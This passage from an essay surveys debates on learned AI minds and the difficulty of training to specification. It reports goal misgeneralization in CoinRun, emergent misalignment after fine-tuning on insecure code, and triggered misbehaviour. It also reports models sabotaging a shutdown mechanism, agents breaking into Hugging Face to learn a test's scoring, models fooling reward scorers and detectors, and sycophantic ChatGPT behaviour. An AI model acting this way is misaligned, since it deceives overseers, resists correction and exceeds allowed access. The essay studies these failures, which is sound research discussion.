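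Children also see, touch and act. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks, has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and received about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model, so by this estimate children learn from a lot of data. But children who are born blind also learn to talk, so sight can't explain how sighted children learn to talk from so few words. In 2024, no entrant in BabyLM's category for models that learn from both pictures and text beat the organisers' own models.

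The difference in data is an argument against learning itself only if a shortage of data stops a learner before it reaches general ability. That has not happened with language, but it could happen with tasks where data is scarce or expensive, such as running a company for ten years or caring for a patient through a long illness.

### Imitation and experience

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, Sutton criticized language models for learning what a person would say rather than what will happen. He pointed out that squirrels manage without going to school. An animal tries something, sees what follows and adjusts, but a model in pretraining never acts, so it has no consequences to learn from. Sutton also argued that a mind needs a goal in the world, and that predicting the next token is not one because it changes nothing outside the model.

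He supports learning and wants much more of it, with an agent that keeps learning from its own actions for as long as it exists. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, give the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more, using a checker to learn which of its attempts were valid.

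Language models have moved some way in this direction, since reinforcement learning already rewards them for what works. The improvement in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 also counts against Sutton's claim that such models cannot work out for themselves what to do. His other complaint still stands, because a model's weights still don't change while it works. Saved notes and long inputs may make up for this, but nobody has shown that they can for a job lasting years.

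### Text and the world

LeCun, who left Meta to found a company that pursues a different approach, has not softened his view. In September 2026, the French publication Alliancy quoted him calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has two main arguments.

One argument is that errors accumulate. Suppose each token has an independent probability e of making the answer wrong, and the model can never correct the error. An answer of n tokens then has a probability of (1 − e)ⁿ of being correct. If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer is almost never correct.

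The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions do not fit current models. A model that writes a chain of thought can correct its earlier mistakes. If a solution to a FrontierMath problem takes 10,000 tokens, e would have to be about two in a million for a model to solve 97.6% of the problems, as GPT-6 Astra did. Either errors are extremely rare or, more plausibly, most of them aren't fatal. The argument may still apply to tasks in which a mistake goes undetected or cannot be undone.

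LeCun's other argument, from *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), is that a mind needs a world model, an internal account of how the world behaves that lets it predict the results of its actions. Guerzhoy classifies this as an argument about what networks can learn, because a large enough network could represent a world model but text may not be enough to teach it one. He finds that a surprising number of objections to language models are based on the same doubt about text.

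Some earlier predictions about the limits of learning from text have failed. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller wrote in 2020 that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, any model trained only on text. Within months, GPT-3 could do such sums. But the ability to do sums is little evidence of what a model can learn from text about pouring water or loading a dishwasher, and experiments on what models learn about maps and orbits have given mixed results.

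LeCun's alternative is also a learned program. He proposes training networks on video to predict an abstract representation of what will happen next, rather than every pixel. In 2025 his group at Meta trained such a system, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories where none of its training data had been collected. This shows that his approach can teach a network something about physical action, but it leaves open whether language models can learn the same thing. Many of them now train on images and video as well.

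### Ghosts and animals

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, responded to Sutton's interview in his essay *Animals vs Ghosts* (October 2025). He agrees that language models are unlike animals but doubts that researchers can build animals, because nobody can rerun the evolution that set up animal brains. He sees pretraining on human writing as an easier substitute, which he calls "our crappy evolution". It produces an imperfect copy of what people have written, which he compares to a ghost. Developers then train this copy further.

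Karpathy is more critical of that further training. In an interview with Patel the same month, he compared reinforcement learning to "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Turing had noticed the same limit in teaching by reward and punishment. When an attempt succeeds, the learning algorithm makes every token in it more likely, including those in wrong turns. Developers have tried scoring each step, but Karpathy pointed out that when a language model does the scoring, the model in training often learns to fool it.

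He also said that models lacked lasting memory and could not learn on the job, and he put AGI about a decade away. The 2026 scores suggest that reinforcement learning has achieved more than he expected, at least on problems with answers a computer can check. They are much weaker evidence about work in which nobody can tell for months whether an attempt succeeded.

Karpathy does not rule out growing a mind through learning. He suggests that ghosts may be to animals what aeroplanes are to birds, which also fly but by different means. On that view, language models could become minds even if Sutton is right that they learn in a way no animal does.

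## The objection that trained systems cannot be made to specification

Someone may accept that learning can produce a mind and still think it a bad way to make one. Engineers usually work to a specification, a statement of what the product must do, and choose each part so that the product will meet it. The makers of a trained system choose a loss and some data, run the training, and then find out what they have made. Soares and Yudkowsky base much of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on this difference. In outline, they argue:

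1. Training selects for behaviour on the training tasks.
2. Many different internal aims would produce that behaviour.
3. The makers cannot read which of these aims they got.
4. A capable system may therefore pursue something that nobody chose.

In this argument, an aim is an outcome that a system keeps bringing about when circumstances change. A chess program aims at checkmate because it finds a way to reach it against many different defences, whether or not the program feels anything. Soares and Yudkowsky compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet food because sugar gave them energy, but their descendants sweeten drinks with sucralose, which gives them almost none.

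*Why does gradient descent matter?*, part of the book's online supplement, calls the result of training "a mostly-working answer stumbled over by a simple optimizer" that works by trial and error. Trial and error is a poor description of backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the loss. But this calculation does not help with anything the loss does not measure.

Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that faithfully pursue a badly chosen purpose. Soares and Yudkowsky's objection goes further, because it applies even if the makers reward exactly what they want.

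### An agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play it. The network earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else, so the reward was exactly what the researchers intended. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

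The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had led to the same moves and the same reward, so the reward did not favour the aim its makers intended. The hundred versions of BERT differed in how well they handled new questions, whereas this agent remained skilled on the new levels but did not pursue the intended aim.

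A simple score can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a replication in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. That looks like partial success, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a player running to the right often bumps into the coin by accident.

Langosco and colleagues also found that one system can contain two different wrong aims. Their method trains two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, an agent acting on the critic's estimates would have stopped there, but the actor ran through it all 114 times.

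In another game, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the researchers meant "yellow things" or "lines". They had never had to decide, and a specification can leave such a question open because nobody thought of it.

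Langosco and colleagues propose a test of whether such an agent has an aim at all. It compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following fixed reactions. They tried this on a small grid where they could list every possible goal. When the goal had moved and an agent still walked to its old place, the path was about eight million times more probable if the agent was pursuing a goal. When an agent got stuck after starting from a new place, fixed reactions explained its path better. The test does not extend to language models, because nobody can list every possible goal of one. It also does not show that the agent contains a learned optimiser with a goal written into it, and Langosco and colleagues do not claim that.

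### How much variety it takes

The failure in CoinRun was easy to fix. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere.

The same remedy worked less well in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues started by always putting the cheese in the top right corner, then varied its position within a growing area around that corner. The mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large, even though by then the cheese was often somewhere else.

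These repairs also depend on knowing what to vary. Anyone watching CoinRun can see that the coin is always on the right, but a language model's training text contains a vast number of such coincidences, and its developers can't look for the ones they haven't thought of. The experiments strongly support the claim that many aims fit the same training, and they also show that a little well-chosen variety can rule out the wrong ones.

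### Insecure code and malicious answers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more surprising case. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no warning to the user. The trained model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and in their tests neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for teaching purposes.

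How often the trained model misbehaved depends on the questions it was asked. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the well-known figure of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the figure was 6%. Later experiments trained models on harmful advice instead of code. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied medical, legal and security advice in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on models trained on medical, financial and sports advice.

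| Further training | Questions | Malicious or harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on insecure code | 8 chosen afterwards | 20% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code | 48 fixed in advance | 6% |
| Four open models on subtly harmful advice | The same 8 | 17% to 35% |
| Four open models on good advice | The same 8 | 0% to 0.4% |
| Models for medicine, finance and sports | 168 outside the training subject | 27% to 35% |

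Other groups have also repeated the result with insecure code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on such code worsened the answers of four large models, two from OpenAI and two from Alibaba.

### Characters learned from text

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated why training a model on bad code can lead it to praise dictators. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after this training. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained models suppressed them.

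Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character because they appear in the text. When the model then trains on bad advice, becoming more like a malicious character lowers the loss. The model also acquires that character's views about dictators. Learning to give insecure code and learning to be malicious both do well on the training data, much as going to the coin and going to the wall did.

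Vetter and colleagues tested this in four open models. In Google's Gemma 3, strengthening one feature connected with attempts to turn a chatbot "evil" produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after training on harmful advice. Only about a fifth of the features that looked relevant had such an effect, though features picked at random almost never did. How much a feature had changed in training did not predict whether strengthening it would produce misaligned answers.

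Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, offers another explanation. He argues that training on insecure code creates nothing new and only erodes the earlier training that made the model behave well. In one of his examples, a Qwen model trained on insecure code gave a murderous sentence about the same probability as the version without that earlier training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that better-behaved models tended to worsen more, which fits this account. But Wang and colleagues got the same broad effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so erosion of that training cannot be the whole explanation.

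Which account is right matters little to Soares and Yudkowsky's argument, because under both, developers asked for a narrow change and got a broad one.

### How general the effect is

The effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code. Only two, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights, became clearly worse in both of their training runs. Across all the models they studied, larger ones tended to be more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67. This counts against the expectation that bigger models will better understand what their makers want.

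Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the broad misbehaviour usually appeared late. In one run, the 671-billion-weight model had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps and did not yet behave measurably worse on other subjects. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, stopping early would have avoided the problem while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. But the researchers chose the stopping point using a test for the misbehaviour, and developers can test only for problems they know about.

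Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are more sceptical about the measurements. In most of these experiments, another language model judges the answers. When they scored the same answers with different judges and cut-off points, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model on harmless but unusual material. It gave misaligned answers in 5.9% of its coherent responses after training on unpopular tastes in art and similar matters, and in 4.5% after training on texts about excrement. Some of the original effect may therefore come from the data being unusual rather than malicious.

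That weakens the story about evil characters, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to build to specification, because harmless data had side effects too. Removing harmful data can also make misalignment worse. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing one fifth of the harmful examples lowered the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which fifth was removed. The most influential examples also differed from one model to another.

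### Models that pass the usual tests

If makers could reliably tell which aim a model had learned, they could train again until they got the right one. The obvious way to tell is to test the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues seemed to show that the damage is easy to repair, since training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's malicious answers to 0.1%.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, later trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good conduct. The models did well on the usual questions, but malicious answers returned when the researchers asked for responses in the form of Python code.

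In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. It gave no malicious answers to the ordinary questions, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when asked what to do if bored on a fishing trip. A developer who does not know that bad examples got into the data has no reason to ask about fish.

Even when a test provokes bad behaviour, the reason may be unclear. Gupta and colleagues discuss experiments in which models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, which looked like self-preservation. A later investigation traced much of the sabotage to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. The same action can come from several aims, so behaviour alone often can't show which one the model has.

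Looking inside a model helps somewhat. Wang and colleagues found that their feature for questionable characters became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model's answers to the usual questions still showed nothing wrong. But they knew what kind of misconduct they were looking for and had the original model for comparison. So Soares and Yudkowsky are right that makers cannot in general read a model's aims, though makers can learn something about them.

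### How far the argument reaches

The argument supports the conclusion that a capable system *may* pursue something nobody chose. CoinRun shows why ability makes this worse, because a skilful agent with the wrong aim reaches the wrong place every time instead of falling into a pit as a clumsy one would.

The evidence from language models is less direct. A model that answers one question in five maliciously and the rest decently has a bad disposition, but it is not steadily pursuing a goal. Much of the training data was also artificial. Vetter and colleagues collected human-written web pages about villains and domination. Training on these pages did not reliably produce the effect, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

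Soares and Yudkowsky argue for a much stronger conclusion, that an AI far more capable than people would almost certainly have aims that lead to everyone's death. This would require that unchosen aims nearly always conflict with human survival and that people be unable to correct them in time. The coin and insecure code examples don't provide evidence for either condition.

### Access to every weight

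Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in "AI is easy to control" (2023) that developers have more control over a network than parents or employers have over a person. Parents and employers can influence a person only from the outside, through rewards, punishments and persuasion, while developers can inspect and adjust every weight, run the network on the same input as often as they like, and undo a change that goes wrong. Belrose and Pope also argue that a network has little room for a secret aim. A person can keep a secret wish for years without acting on it, but gradient descent keeps adjusting every weight that affects the loss, so it should gradually remove anything that does not help reduce it.

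The comparison with people is fair, and developers do have advantages. But access to a network's weights gives developers control only if they know which weights to adjust. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* argues that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on inside the network. Even if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main job, we could not tell from a list of those jobs what the whole system will try to achieve.

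The claim about secret aims also requires that a bad aim affect the loss during training. An aim that influences behaviour only in situations missing from the training data could survive, just as training left the idle neuron in the two-neuron network unchanged. That may be why 10,000 examples of ordinary good conduct did not remove the response to Python formatting. Weight decay would shrink unused weights over time, but in a large network the same weights usually also serve other purposes.

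Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* emphasises the same advantages. A researcher can measure everything in a network and repeat any experiment, whereas a biologist has to work with imperfect instruments and living subjects. The essay's rough estimate is that fewer than 150 people in the world work on interpretability full time, so much may remain to be found. It also acknowledges that success is not guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will ever be able to explain.

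Its own first example shows that access to a model's weights is of little use without understanding them. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage rash decisions. OpenAI had all the weights, and its expert testers had said that the model seemed "off", but the company recognised the problem only when users reported it.

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that there may be an easy technical solution to controlling AI. He argues that AI could take over anyway, because developers compete with one another and may fail to coordinate. This is a reason to worry about how people use machine learning, but it does not settle whether trained systems can meet a specification.

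### The record so far

Another reply is that training has so far produced largely cooperative systems. Hundreds of millions of people use language models, which mostly do what their users ask and decline to help with serious harm. In the experiments by Vetter and colleagues, models trained on good advice gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time, even to questions meant to provoke such answers.

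The insecure-code experiments also support this side. If a model generalises from bad code to other bad conduct, it should generalise from good conduct too, and Wang and colleagues found that training on correct health advice repaired most of the damage done by training on insecure code. Developers would then not have to foresee every situation, because a model trained to be honest and helpful in many cases would tend to be so in others.

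This reply works only if past behaviour is a good guide to untested situations and to systems much more capable than today's. The fish recipes show that it can be a poor guide to untested situations, and the greater susceptibility of large models is a reason to doubt that it will be a good guide to more capable systems. The harm a failure does also matters. A chatbot that behaves badly in one conversation in a thousand is a nuisance, but an agent in charge of a company's computers may do serious damage with a single failure.

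The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) concluded that OpenAI's own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while undergoing a security test in July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had to reconstruct the agents' motives from outside. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

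### Proofs and readable networks

Without any learning, people would have to write a mind by hand, as Cyc's team tried to do. Most proposals for more reliable systems keep learning and change the human work around it.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers prove a system is safe. Their approach needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system's actions meet that specification. The system itself can be a trained network that nobody understands, as long as its actions pass the check.

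A proof that an office's heating will never let a room fall below 16 °C holds for the real building only if the proof's model of how the building loses heat is right. If the model leaves out open windows, the room can still get cold even though the proof is valid. Engineers can model heating well, but nobody knows how to write a model that predicts which sentences will do harm when an assistant talks to people about their health or money. Existing proofs about neural networks cover small ones with narrow tasks, such as avoiding collisions between aircraft.

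Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to read. In *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), they trained small language models while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They could then trace, for example, how a model closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A few neurons detect the opening mark and its type, and attention carries that information to the end.

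At a given size, a model with fewer nonzero weights is easier to read but predicts text less well. It also takes far more computation to train and run than an ordinary model of the same ability. Making the whole network larger improves the trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and current language models have thousands of times as many.

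Eric Michaud and colleagues go further in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024) and replace the network with ordinary code. Their program trains a small network on a task, identifies the whole numbers the network is in effect storing in its memory, and looks for short formulas that describe how those numbers change. It then writes the formulas as Python. The method succeeded on 32 of 62 simple tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 could not solve when asked to write the program directly.

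In this approach, learning finds the method, and people get a program they can read, test and perhaps prove correct. The approach works only if what the network has learned fits into a short program, which may not be true of a network that recognises faces.

### Guiding what a network learns

Goodfire wants to intervene earlier, while the network is still learning. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that trains on arithmetic answers written in the style of a pirate, and so gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. The researchers split the gradient into parts that correspond to features with recognisable meanings, such as "arithmetic" or "pirate speech". A developer could then keep the change to arithmetic and reject the change to speech.

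Deleting the pirate part of the gradient doesn't work, because training on the data still rewards pirate speech and the network learns another way to produce it. The company says it has methods that avoid this. So far these methods can shape fairly simple behaviour, remove something a model has learned, or rewire small circuits. Guiding complicated behaviour is a long-term goal, and it depends on the same incomplete tools for interpreting features that researchers use on finished models.

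If this worked, it would weaken the objection at its starting point, because developers could select among the possible causes of a behaviour as well as for the behaviour itself. In the coin example, they could see during training that the agent was learning "go right" and reject it, without having to think of moving the coin.

A network may learn to pass the checks that guide its training without losing the faults they are meant to detect. For example, a developer might train a simple detector to recognise from a model's internal activity when the model is making something up, then penalise the model whenever the detector responds. Training can then change that activity so that the detector no longer responds, while the model goes on making things up. Goodfire reports that it avoided this by running the detector on a frozen copy of the model, whose activity training can't change, and that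 the detector still worked on the trained model afterwards. These are the company's own results, and they cover only one kind of fault.

Developers would also lose some independent evidence, because a tool that has helped to shape a model is a poor test of it. Goodfire suggests using one set of tools to guide training and a different set to test the result. It concedes that no one has tried this on a leading model, and that the tools may share assumptions about how networks represent things. If they do, both sets could miss the same fault.
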